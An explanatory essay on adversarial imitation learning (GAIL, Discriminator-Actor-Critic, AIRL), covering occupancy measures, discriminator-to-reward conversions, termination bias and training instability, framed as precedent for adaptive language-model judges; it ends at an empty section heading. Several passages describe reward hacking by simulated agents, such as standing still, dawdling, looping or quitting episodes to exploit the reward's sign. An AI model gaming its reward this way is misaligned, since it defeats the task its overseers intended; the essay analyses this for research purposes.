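# Adversarial imitation learning as a precedent for judges that adapt with the agents they reward

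## What does it mean for a reward to adapt to the agent it trains?

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of methods for training an agent to reproduce an expert's recorded behaviour. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent receives more reward when the discriminator scores its behaviour as closer to the expert's. Training alternates between improving the agent against the current discriminator and training the discriminator on the agent's latest behaviour. The methods date from 2016 and were developed in robotics and simulated control. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built similar loops around large language models, in which one model writes answers and another, which changes during the same training run, grades them.

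### States, actions and rewards

Take a simulated walker, a two-legged figure in a physics simulator, and a handful of recordings of an expert walking. At any moment the walker's *state* is the position and speed of its body and joints, and its *action* is the set of torques that its motors apply. The *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule by which it chooses actions: the probability of action a in state s. After each action the simulator computes the next state, and a *reward* function R(s, a) assigns the step a number. The *return* is the sum of these numbers over the whole walk, usually with later rewards discounted, and its expected value is

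J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that makes J(π) as large as possible.

The environment fixes the states, the actions and the physics, but somebody has to supply the reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the walker to illustrate a handmade reward, which combines a bonus for staying upright, a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for control effort. If the bonus for staying upright is too large, a walker that stands still may outscore one that risks a fall by walking. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal without improving what the signal was meant to measure.

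For many tasks, nobody can write a good reward formula. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives driving and knot-tying as examples of tasks that are far easier to demonstrate than to define a reward for. A natural-looking walk is probably another. The designer must then train a policy using only a reference set, the fixed examples to imitate.

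### Behavioural cloning and its errors

The direct method is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state. Each recorded state-action pair is a training example, like a labelled image used to train a classifier. This method can work well. Osa and colleagues count ALVINN, a 1988 driving system, among the field's early successes. Its network mapped camera images to steering and had a single hidden layer of five units.

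A cloned policy has trouble after a mistake because it trains only on states from the expert's walks, while its own earlier actions determine the states it reaches during execution. A misplaced foot produces a lean that no recording contains, so the policy's next action is likely to be worse. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies the problem. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε on the expert's states and the walk lasts T steps. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the walk is at most about Tε, and one mistake can spoil up to T remaining steps. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach the order of T²ε, compared with Tε if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes. For an error rate of one in ten thousand and a walk of a thousand steps, the two figures are 100 and 0.1.

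Their remedy, the DAgger algorithm, runs the learned policy, collects the expert's choice of action in the states the policy reached, adds those choices to the data and trains again. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, DAgger's mistakes grow only in proportion to T. Some such assumption is necessary. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in general no algorithm can avoid the squared growth, even if it can query the expert. DAgger also needs an expert who can answer queries during training, so it cannot work from recordings alone.

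The T² formula does not settle how badly cloning errors compound in practice. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. The analysis assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy, that one set of parameters serves for every time step, and that the total reward stays within a fixed range however long the task. Under those conditions, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the length of the task, and the paper's cloning runs on a simulated walker were consistent with this result.

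Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for continuous actions such as torques, a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. The proof uses specially constructed systems that an ordinary simulated walker need not resemble, so it does not contradict the walker runs of Foster and colleagues. The result covers any algorithm that learns from recordings alone, but not methods such as adversarial imitation, which let the agent keep practising in the environment.

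When actions are discrete, like the words and word fragments a language model produces, errors compound at most polynomially. So one of the main reasons to look beyond cloning in robotics is weaker for text.

### Inferring a reward, and learning from a classifier

Inverse reinforcement learning goes the long way round. Its user first infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be the best available, and then trains a policy on that reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, work with a version that, rewritten from costs into rewards, chooses R to maximise

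J_R(expert) − max over π of [ J_R(π) + H(π) ]

J_R is the return under the candidate reward R, and H(π) measures how random the policy is. The formula favours rewards under which the expert does well and every other policy does badly. Ho and Ermon argue that compounding error is not an issue because the formula compares whole walks rather than single steps. An inferred reward may also work in new situations. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose builders learned a reward for footsteps as a function of the terrain's features, so the robot could plan its steps on other terrain.

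The method has two drawbacks. First, many different rewards explain the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere makes any walk optimal), and the entropy term H is one way to choose among them. Second, the method takes a lot of computation, because the "max over π" inside the formula is a full reinforcement learning problem that classic algorithms solve again for every candidate reward.

A cheaper comparison between policy and expert came from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced, a generator G turns random noise z into samples, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample x came from the reference set and not from G. The authors compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on one quantity,

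E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

which D's updates push up and G's updates push down, in alternation. For a generator held still, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_G(x))

where p_ref and p_G are the frequencies of x in the reference data and in the generator's output. A sample three times as common in the reference data as in the output scores 3/4. When the two distributions coincide, D* is 1/2 everywhere, and the discriminator can do no better than a coin toss.

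Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, replaces the generator with the walker's policy and the real images with the expert's state-action pairs. It uses the discriminator's output as the reward for each step, so each round needs one policy update instead of a full run of reinforcement learning.

### Where the reward comes from, and whether it changes

The reward can come from a fixed formula, a learned model that stays frozen while the policy trains, or a learned model that changes along with the policy.

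The walker's hand-made sum is a fixed formula. Language models have an equivalent in verifiable rewards, which a program computes with an explicit check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution or running a formal proof through a solver. The same behaviour earns the same reward throughout training. Any flaw in the formula also remains, so the policy has the whole run to learn to exploit it.

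A frozen reward model comes from splitting training into two stages. Yu and colleagues illustrate this recipe with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. First, people rank a model's responses, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. Then the language model trains to maximise the predicted score, which doesn't require the reward model to change.

The reward is changed anyway because the policy changes during training. A reward model is accurate, at best, near its training data, and reinforcement learning drives the policy towards whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour the data doesn't cover. Suppose a reward model for the walker learned only from clips of an untrained figure flailing on the ground. It may have learned, correctly, that a higher torso is better. Once the walker can stand, that rule no longer separates a good gait from a bad one,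 and a policy that keeps maximising it may learn to hop or stretch. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) similarly argues that, for text, a finite dataset drawn from one earlier policy is unlikely to yield accurate estimates for all prompt-response pairs, so an answer the learned model prefers may do poorly by the true preference.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) designed the system in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* around this problem. It runs three processes at once: the policy acts and trains on predicted rewards, people watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's recent behaviour and mark the better one, and the reward predictor trains on all the comparisons gathered so far. People give more labels early in training and fewer later, to balance the value of a good predictor at the start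 against the "need to adapt the predictor as the RL agent learns and encounters new states".

Co-training means updating the source of reward and the policy in alternation during one run. The drawback is that the reward changes while the policy is learning, so a step that earned a high reward earlier may earn a low one now. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred learning algorithms that tolerate changes in the reward. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, describes these as on-policy algorithms, meaning that they learn only from the current policy's behaviour.

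Like Christiano's predictor, a discriminator keeps changing during training, but for a different reason. The predictor estimates what people prefer, which stays fixed. New labels correct the estimate in regions that the policy has newly reached, and if the predictor ever became perfect, the updates could stop. The discriminator's target moves because the formula for D* contains the policy's own distribution, so the correct score for a step depends on how often the policy currently takes it. A good stride's score falls if the walker overuses it and rises if the walker stops using it. When imitation succeeds completely, every step scores 1/2 and the reward no longer favours one action over another.

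The labels also come from different sources. Christiano's predictor relies on people to compare new clips throughout the run, whereas a discriminator's labels are automatic, because whatever the policy produces is by definition an example of "not the expert". Updating the discriminator therefore takes no human labelling, but it also adds no new information about what good behaviour is. All of that information is in the reference set, which does not grow.

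### Language models as judges

A language-model judge is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, or a preference between two answers, for use as a reward. The terms used for the walker also apply here. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the policy is the distribution over answers of the model being trained. The reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. Yu and colleagues report that some researchers use off-the-shelf models as judges, while others first fine-tune them on task data. Judges are most useful where no explicit check exists, as with advice, summaries or essays.

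A frozen judge keeps its weights while the policy trains, so the policy can drift towards answers that the judge scores unreliably, as with any frozen reward model. An adaptive judge is updated during the run, in either of the two ways described above. Fresh labels, from people or from a correctness check, can improve its estimate of quality, as in Christiano's system. Or it can train to separate the policy's answers from a reference set written by people or by a stronger model, which makes it a discriminator for text. The distinction matters when drawing lessons from control, because an argument that depends on D* drifting towards 1/2 applies to a discriminator but may not apply to a judge that learns from correctness labels.

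Among rewards defined by comparison with the current policy, the discriminator has the longest record in reinforcement learning. For ten years researchers have studied whether training it alongside the policy converges, which features of the data it relies on, and whether its reward is still useful after training ends. Their answers may not apply to judges, because Ho and Ermon's discriminators were small networks that started from random weights, while a judge starts with what a language model has learned from its training text. How much can we learn from the discriminator about judges that adapt with the models they reward?

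## How does GAIL turn a classifier into a reward?

Ho and Ermon arrived at the classifier by analysing inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the expert's behaviour. They worked out that training a policy on this reward produces one that visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert, in similar proportions. A classifier can measure how far a policy is from this match, and its output can serve as the reward for bringing the policy closer.

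### Matching what the expert visits

The argument rests on the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair of state and action:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · [ P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + … ]

P(s_t = s) is the probability that the walker is in state s at step t. With γ = 0.99, a pair that the walker is certain to visit at steps 0 and 10, and at no other time, has a weight of 1 + 0.90 = 1.90. In a walk that never ends, the weights of all pairs add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the weights by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1 and form a probability distribution.

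With this definition, the return becomes a weighted sum, J(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) R(s, a). Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, and dividing ρ(s, a) by the total weight of state s recovers that policy's π(a|s). Searching over policies is therefore equivalent to searching over occupancy measures, which is mathematically easier because occupancy measures form a convex set.

Since many rewards explain the same recordings, the first stage of the recipe needs some restriction. As Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out, routes that the expert never took can carry any reward at all, provided they earn less than the expert's. Ho and Ermon subtract a penalty ψ(R), a convex function that makes some rewards more expensive than others. Written with occupancy measures, and with ρ_E for the expert's, the problem is

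max over R, min over π of [ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) R − H(π) − ψ(R) ]

Because of the convexity, the maximum and the minimum can change places without altering the solution. The policy then solves

min over π of [ d(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π) ], where d(ρ_π, ρ_E) = max over R of [ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) R − ψ(R) ]

The quantity d is the largest advantage, after the penalty, that any reward can give the expert over the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning thus amounts to minimising a distance between the expert's and the policy's occupancy measures, and the penalty determines which distance.

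If ψ is constant, a reward can magnify the smallest mismatch without limit, so d is infinite unless the two measures are identical. This is useless with only a handful of recordings, because most state-action pairs never occur in them, and a policy that matched them exactly could never visit those pairs. Earlier methods, called apprenticeship learning, allowed only rewards that were weighted sums of a few chosen features, such as a walker's speed or the height of its torso. The policy then has to match only the expert's averages on those features. If no weighted sum explains the expert's behavior well, a policy can match all of these averages and still not walk like the expert.

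The penalty in GAIL permits any positive reward function. Its cost is the average, over the expert's pairs, of

R − log(1 − e^(−R))

This cost is lowest at R = log 2, about 0.69, and climbs steeply as R approaches zero, so a reward that gives the expert almost nothing is expensive. A change of variable brings in the classifier. Write R = −log(1 − D), with D between 0 and 1, so that 1 − e^(−R) = D. The expert's reward cancels against the first term of the penalty, which leaves

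d(ρ_π, ρ_E) = max over D of { E_expert[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] }

This is the training objective of a classifier that separates the expert's pairs from the policy's, the same one that image generation uses. The best D is ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). With that D inserted, d equals, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence

KL(ρ_E ‖ m) + KL(ρ_π ‖ m)

where m is the average of the two measures and KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. The sum is zero only when policy and expert match.

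The change of variable also gives the policy's reward, −log(1 − D) at each step. Ho and Ermon's paper reverses the class labels and trains the policy to minimise log D, which is equivalent.

### The algorithm, line by line

GAIL starts from the expert's recordings, a policy network and a discriminator network, and repeats three lines.

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the pairs it visits.
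2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator's weights in the direction that increases E_expert[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)]. This raises D on the recorded pairs and lowers it on the pairs from line 1.
3. Take one step on the policy's weights, with −log(1 − D) from the updated discriminator as the reward.

The policy's step follows the gradient

E_π[ ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s, a) ] + λ ∇H(π)

Q(s, a) is the discounted sum of rewards from that pair onwards, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. The step makes actions with a high Q more likely. An action that leaves the walker leaning reduces the rewards of later steps, which lowers its Q even if the action itself resembled the expert's. Behavioural cloning does not account for these later effects.

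An image generator can learn more directly, because the gradient of the discriminator's score passes back through the pixels into the generator's weights. In GAIL, the simulator lies between an action and the next state, and the algorithm treats it as a black box. The policy therefore receives a number for each step and has to learn by trial and error how to raise it. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) also stress this difference in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*.

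For line 3, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). TRPO uses the sampled walks to estimate which change of weights would raise the return, then moves the weights in that direction while limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the sampled states. The limit is meant to stop a noisy gradient estimate from wrecking the policy. It probably also helps because the discriminator has trained on the current policy's behaviour, so its scores mean little for a policy that behaves very differently.

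One gradient step rarely brings the discriminator to its optimum, so the reward during training only approximates the one in the derivation. The proof describes the point at which the policy and discriminator are both optimal, but it does not establish that alternating updates to the two will reach that point.

### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks. Three are small, classic control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The other six run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Reacher, an arm has to move its tip to a target. In HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, a simulated body has to travel. The humanoid's state has 376 numbers and its action has 17.

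Each task has a true reward. The expert policies were trained on it, also with TRPO, but it was used only to evaluate the imitators. The imitators received 1 to 25 recorded trajectories (80 to 240 for the humanoid), each cut down to about 50 state-action pairs. The baselines were behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship methods, feature expectation matching and a game-theoretic variant that minimises the worst shortfall on any single feature.

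| Task and number of walks | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 | 14 | 3571 | 51 | 3572 | 3614 |
| HalfCheetah, 4 | −282 | 4463 | −494 | 734 | 4516 |
| Walker, 4 | 1 | 6717 | 32 | 3648 | 4878 |
| Ant, 4 | −70 | 4228 | 1612 | −2053 | 3187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 9575 | 1397 | 5093 | 10201 |
| Reacher, 4 | −43 | −4 | −11 | not reported | −67 |

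GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's score in almost every MuJoCo setting, often with the smallest dataset. Its lead over the baselines was less consistent than the paper suggests. With four expert demonstrations on Walker, the game-theoretic baseline scored 4946, slightly above GAIL. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always beat the baselines on the classic tasks, but their table shows feature matching ahead in four cells, by about two points or less, which is well within the spread between runs.

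Reacher was GAIL's weakest task. With four walks, GAIL scored below a random policy, while cloning came close to the expert. GAIL's mean was −67 with a standard deviation of 89, which suggests that only some runs went badly wrong. Adding an entropy term with λ = 0.001 raised the mean to −32, a statistically significant improvement at the 5% level. Ho and Ermon used this term only on Reacher. With 11 walks, the two methods scored about the same. With 18, cloning led again, though only narrowly when GAIL had the entropy term.

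The comparison with cloning also depends on how the recordings were thinned. The imitators saw only a subsample of each walk. Kostrikov and colleagues, who repeated the procedure by keeping every twentieth step, explain that it is meant to make imitation harder. They report that cloning is competitive with GAIL when complete walks are used. The table therefore shows that GAIL has an advantage when demonstrations are scarce, but not that it is better in general.

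GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. Four subsampled demonstrations contain about 200 state-action pairs. The policy then practised on 25 million pairs for each of Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant, in 500 rounds of 50,000, and on 75 million for the humanoid. Ho and Ermon found this comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. They expected the policy to learn considerably faster if it started from behavioural cloning.

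### One state, two actions

A tiny example makes the reward easier to follow. Suppose there is one state and two actions. The expert chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the policy chooses each half the time. The best discriminator gives

D(A) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615
D(B) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286

The log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), are 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B. They equal the log of the ratio of the expert's frequency to the policy's, which is log(0.8/0.5) for A and log(0.2/0.5) for B. The value is positive when the policy takes an action less often than the expert does, and negative when it takes the action more often.

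If the discriminator stopped changing at this point, the policy would earn most by choosing A every time, and it would overshoot the expert's 80%. It can learn the expert's mixture because the reward moves. Suppose the policy reaches 90% A. The retrained discriminator outputs 0.47 for A and 0.67 for B, so B now earns more and the policy has a reason to turn back. At exactly 80%, D is 0.5 for both actions and neither pays better than the other. (A discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere is also a poor teacher for any new policy, which limits its reuse.)

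### Three conversions of D

GAIL's −log(1 − D) is one of several ways to turn D into a reward. Another common choice is log D. A third is the log-odds, which the AIRL method uses. For the example above, in natural logarithms, they give

| Reward | A | B | Either action at a perfect match | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.69 | always positive |
| log D | −0.49 | −1.25 | −0.69 | always negative |
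| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 | either |

All the conversions rank A above B, and all give a constant reward once the policy matches the expert. Chirra and colleagues show that each corresponds to a different distance between the occupancy measures. With the log-odds, for instance, the policy's average reward under the best discriminator is minus KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E). The reward −log(1 − D) changes most where the expert visits more often than the policy and is nearly flat where the policy visits more often, while log D does the reverse.

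In a task of fixed length, these differences affect how smoothly the policy learns, but they matter more when the agent's actions determine how long an episode lasts. Ho and Ermon's derivation assumes episodes that never end, so every occupancy measure has the same total weight and a constant bonus on every step helps all policies equally. In many tasks, though, the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or falls over, and the usual implementation counts all reward after that point as zero. Zero is worse than any step under −log(1 − D), where rewards are always positive, and better than any step under log D, where they are always negative.

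Take an agent five steps from a goal, and suppose the discriminator gives 0.5 to each expert-like step and 0.1 to any other. The agent can finish in five steps. It can dawdle by stepping forward and back twice before it finishes, which takes nine steps, two of them backward. Or it can quit, with a single wrong step that ends the episode. The undiscounted returns are

| Route | −log(1 − D) | log D | Log-odds |
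|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 3.47 | −3.47 | 0 |
| Dawdle | **5.06** | −9.46 | −4.39 |
| Quit | 0.11 | **−2.30** | −2.20 |

The agent gets the most reward by dawdling if the reward is −log(1 − D), by quitting if it is log D, and by finishing if it is the log-odds. Early in training, though, quitting can be best even with the log-odds, because an untrained policy is easy to tell from an expert and D is low nearly everywhere. If the five good steps score 0.3 instead of 0.5, their log-odds sum to −4.24, and quitting again gets the most reward. Kostrikov and colleagues describe this problem with AIRL's reward early in training.

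A language model that receives one score for a finished answer avoids this bias, since a longer answer doesn't collect more scores. A discriminator that scored every word would bring it back.

### Does the bias show up in practice?

The scores of 0.5 and 0.1 above are invented, but Kostrikov and colleagues obtain the same result with a discriminator at its optimum. In their example, the expert goes from a start through a middle to a goal, while the policy goes back from the middle to the start once before finishing. The step from start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the policy's, so D is 1/2 there. The final step makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the policy's, so D is 2/3. The expert never takes the backward step, so D is 0. The reward −log(1 − D) is then 0.69 for the step from start to middle, 1.10 for the final step and 0 for the backward step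 (the paper gives 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are base-10 logarithms). At γ = 0.99, the detour has a return of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the direct route.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculate when an agent earns more by looping forever than by finishing the task. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and zero for anything else. An agent about to take the last step can take it and collect R once, or put that step off forever and collect R on every second step. Looping gives the higher return once γ exceeds 0.618, and most applications set γ close to 1. Both calculations assume a fixed discriminator. Retraining would raise the score of the final step as the policy neglected it, so the calculations show an incentive to loop but do not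 prove that training ends in a loop.

The experiments suggest that the incentive to prolong episodes is strong. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator on Hopper with a constant 0.5, so the agent earned 0.69 per step whatever it did. With no demonstrations and no learned reward, it scored about 1000, roughly a third of the expert's score but more than behavioural cloning achieved. Hopper's episodes end when the body falls, so a positive reward at every step teaches the agent to stay upright. Some of GAIL's success on such tasks may therefore come from the sign of its reward rather than from anything the discriminator learned.

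The same reward failed on tasks that call for speed. A simulated Kuka robot arm had to touch a given block as quickly as possible in one task and push one block against another in the other. People supplied 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset and controller. With −log(1 − D) and no correction, the agent did not learn to imitate the demonstrations at all.

Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the method that Kostrikov and colleagues propose, corrects the treatment of endings. When an episode stops, the agent passes into an artificial absorbing state, which it can never leave. An extra number in the state vector marks it. Expert recordings end in the same state, so the discriminator learns a score for it as for any other, and the reward for the last step becomes

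r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing) + γ² r(absorbing) + …

This restores the original derivation's assumption that episodes never end. In the five-step example, suppose the absorbing state scores D = 0.5 and γ is 0.99. Finishing now returns 69.3, quitting 68.7 and dawdling 68.2, so the right route has the highest return even when the reward is always positive. With this change, the Kuka agent learned to imitate its human teachers.

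Discriminator-Actor-Critic also needs less interaction with the simulator than GAIL, by a factor of about ten on average. GAIL discards each batch of walks after one round. Discriminator-Actor-Critic keeps them in a replay buffer, a store of past behaviour that it samples again in later updates, and recomputes the rewards with the latest discriminator each time. The discriminator then compares the expert with a blend of all the policies so far instead of the current one. Reweighting the samples would correct for this, but the weights are hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that the method worked well without them.

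The returns of 69.3 and 68.7 also suggest a weakness. Nearly all of the reward comes from the absorbing state, which the agent enters whether it reaches the goal or fails. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, an episode ends when the agent opens any of four coloured doors, but only the red door counts as success. Their version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic succeeded in 26% of trials, about the same rate as an agent that opens a door at random. GAIL with the reward −log(1 − D) never succeeded, while the log D reward succeeded in 93% of trials and the log-odds reward in 97%.

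Across all five grid worlds, agents trained with the log-odds reward succeeded in 91% to 100% of trials, and those trained with −log(1 − D) in at most 3%. Jena and colleagues call the log-odds a neutral reward because the penalty for a step away from the expert's path is about as large as the reward for a step along it, so an agent gains nothing by looping. The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, because each figure comes from three training runs, the gap between the log-odds and log D is small, and the competing method was the researchers' own version without a replay buffer. In an empty room, where reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode, agents given a constant reward of log 0.5 also solved the task every time, without any demonstrations.

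Neutral rewards did much worse on walking tasks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight ways of turning the classifier's output, D, into a reward on six control tasks, with five demonstrations each. On a scale where the expert scores 1, GAIL with −log(1 − D) scored above 0.9 on every task. The log-odds reward matched it on HalfCheetah and Reacher, but scored 0.32 on BipedalWalker and about zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker. Results for log D were similar. HalfCheetah and Reacher are the only two tasks whose episodes always run to full length, so the low scores on the other tasks are probably due to agents ending episodes early.

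The learning algorithm also matters. When Wang switched to training the policy with a method that uses a replay buffer, the log-odds reward did well on BipedalWalker. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL, reports a negligible difference between AIRL and GAIL on standard imitation tasks.

Chirra and colleagues found a similar split in 2025. On MuJoCo tasks that they fixed at 1000 steps, the log-odds did slightly better than −log(1 − D). On MinAtar, a set of miniature arcade games in which a mistake can end the episode, the log-odds and log D both did poorly. They likewise suspect that the agents learned to lose quickly because the rewards were mostly negative.

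They then searched for a better conversion automatically. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, proposed formulas by combining earlier ones, and each formula trained a policy on the game Space Invaders. The search kept the formulas whose policies behaved most like the expert. After 200 candidates the best was

r = 0.5 · D · [ tanh(x) + 1 ], where x is the log-odds of D

This reward stays between 0 and 1 and is close to zero for behaviour that the expert almost never shows. At x = −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with near-random play, GAIL's −log(1 − D) is still 0.13, and they blame such rewards for noise in GAIL's training. The new formula scored 12.5% higher than GAIL on Space Invaders and had the best average on games and control tasks outside the search. It beat GAIL in three of the five settings tested for regularising the discriminator. An always-positive reward like this one is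 most likely to fail when the agent must finish quickly. None of the tests required that, since they were arcade games, where survival helps, and control tasks of fixed length.

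## Does the loop between discriminator and policy settle down?

In GAIL's derivation, training ends when the policy matches the expert and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. Three claims about this end point are easy to confuse. The first is that an equilibrium exists, meaning a policy and a discriminator that further updates would leave unchanged. The second is that the policy at this equilibrium behaves like the expert, and the third is that alternating updates reach it. The third claim needs its own proof because a system can have an equilibrium and never settle there. A frictionless pendulum is at equilibrium when it hangs straight down, but if it starts to one side, it swings through that position forever.

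The derivation shows that, for an idealised discriminator that can take any value at each state-action pair, the equilibrium exists and reproduces the expert's behaviour. Whether training reaches it depends largely on how large the updates are and whether anything damps the interaction between discriminator and policy.

### Steps that are too large

In the two-action example, the expert chooses A 80% of the time and the policy starts at 50%. A policy that fully exploits the first discriminator's scores jumps to 100% A. The refitted discriminator then outputs 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for A and 0.2/0.2 = 1 for B, because every B in the data now comes from the expert. At D = 1, both −log(1 − D) and the log-odds are infinite, so the best response is 100% B. Another refit gives 1 for A and 0.17 for B, and the policy flips back. It jumps over the equilibrium every time. (In real training the flips are less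 clean, because a policy has to try B occasionally to discover its reward, and a neural network's output stops short of exactly 1.)

The formula for the best discriminator doesn't rule this out, because the proof that Chirra and colleagues give holds both distributions fixed.

Smaller policy steps solve the problem here. Suppose each action's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(ηr), where r is the log-odds reward and η is the step size. *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) analyses a version of TRPO that uses this rule. If the discriminator refits completely after every step, each round multiplies the gap between the policy's and the expert's log-odds of choosing A by 1 − η. The policy's share of A then changes as follows.

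| Step size η | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 53% | 57% | 59% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1.9 | 50% | 93% | 57% | 92% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 97% | 15% | 99.8% |

The policy converges when the step size η is below 2, though it overshoots on the way if η is above 1. When η is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. Fully exploiting the discriminator corresponds to an infinite step. TRPO's limit on how far the policy may move in one round therefore helps prevent growing overshoots as well as protecting against noise.

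Because η multiplies r, an extreme reward has the same effect as a large step. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) met this problem in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, using rewards derived from the KL divergence. One of their formulas was e^(v−1), where v is the discriminator's raw output before it is converted into a probability. At v = 5 the reward is 55, and at v = 10 it is 8,103. With this formula, and with one for the reverse KL divergence, training crashed in every environment they tried because the policy gradients exploded. They note that other researchers had avoided such crashes by clipping the discriminator's output. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) also links unstable learning to the very large gradients that small changes in the discriminator's output can cause.

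### Going round in circles

Small steps are not always enough. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, study a game with a single number on each side. All the reference data sit at 0, and the generator outputs one number, x. The discriminator has one weight, y, and gives the position x a score of −xy, where a higher score means closer to the reference data. The generator changes x to raise this score, and the discriminator changes y to lower it. In the simplest version, with a step size of 0.1, one round of training is

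x becomes x − 0.1y
y becomes y + 0.1x

At the only equilibrium, x = y = 0, the generator reproduces the data exactly. But every round multiplies x² + y² by 1.01, so the distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% a round and reaches 1.64 times its starting value after 100 rounds. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance grows at every step size. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the two numbers circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it.

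The cause is a quarter-turn lag between the two sides. While x is positive, y keeps rising, so y is at its largest when x reaches 0 and pushes x into negative values. y must then fall below 0 before it can push x back. Even if x starts at 0, nothing draws y towards 0.

This calculation updates both numbers at once. If the discriminator instead updates using the generator's new position, as in GAIL's alternating scheme, the spiral becomes a closed loop that takes about 63 rounds at this step size. The pair no longer drifts away from the equilibrium, but it doesn't approach it either.

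Damping only the discriminator is enough to make the game converge, even with simultaneous updates. If the discriminator also loses a tenth of its weight each round, so that y becomes y + 0.1x − 0.1y, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by an average of 4.6% a round. After 100 rounds, it is around a hundredth of its starting value. In this game, subtracting 0.1y is equivalent to applying a gradient penalty to the discriminator.

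According to Mescheder and colleagues, ordinary GAN training converges if it starts close enough to the solution and both distributions spread over the whole space, but it can fail when they occupy only a thin slice of it. The two-action example is the easy case, because expert and policy both use both actions and every such policy has a well-defined best discriminator. The one-number game is the hard case, because a best discriminator exists only at x = 0. Anywhere else, a steeper slope always separates the two points better. An expert walker is probably closer to the hard case, since a good gait coordinates the joints so tightly that the recorded state-action pairs fill little of the available space.

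### A control-theoretic account of GAIL

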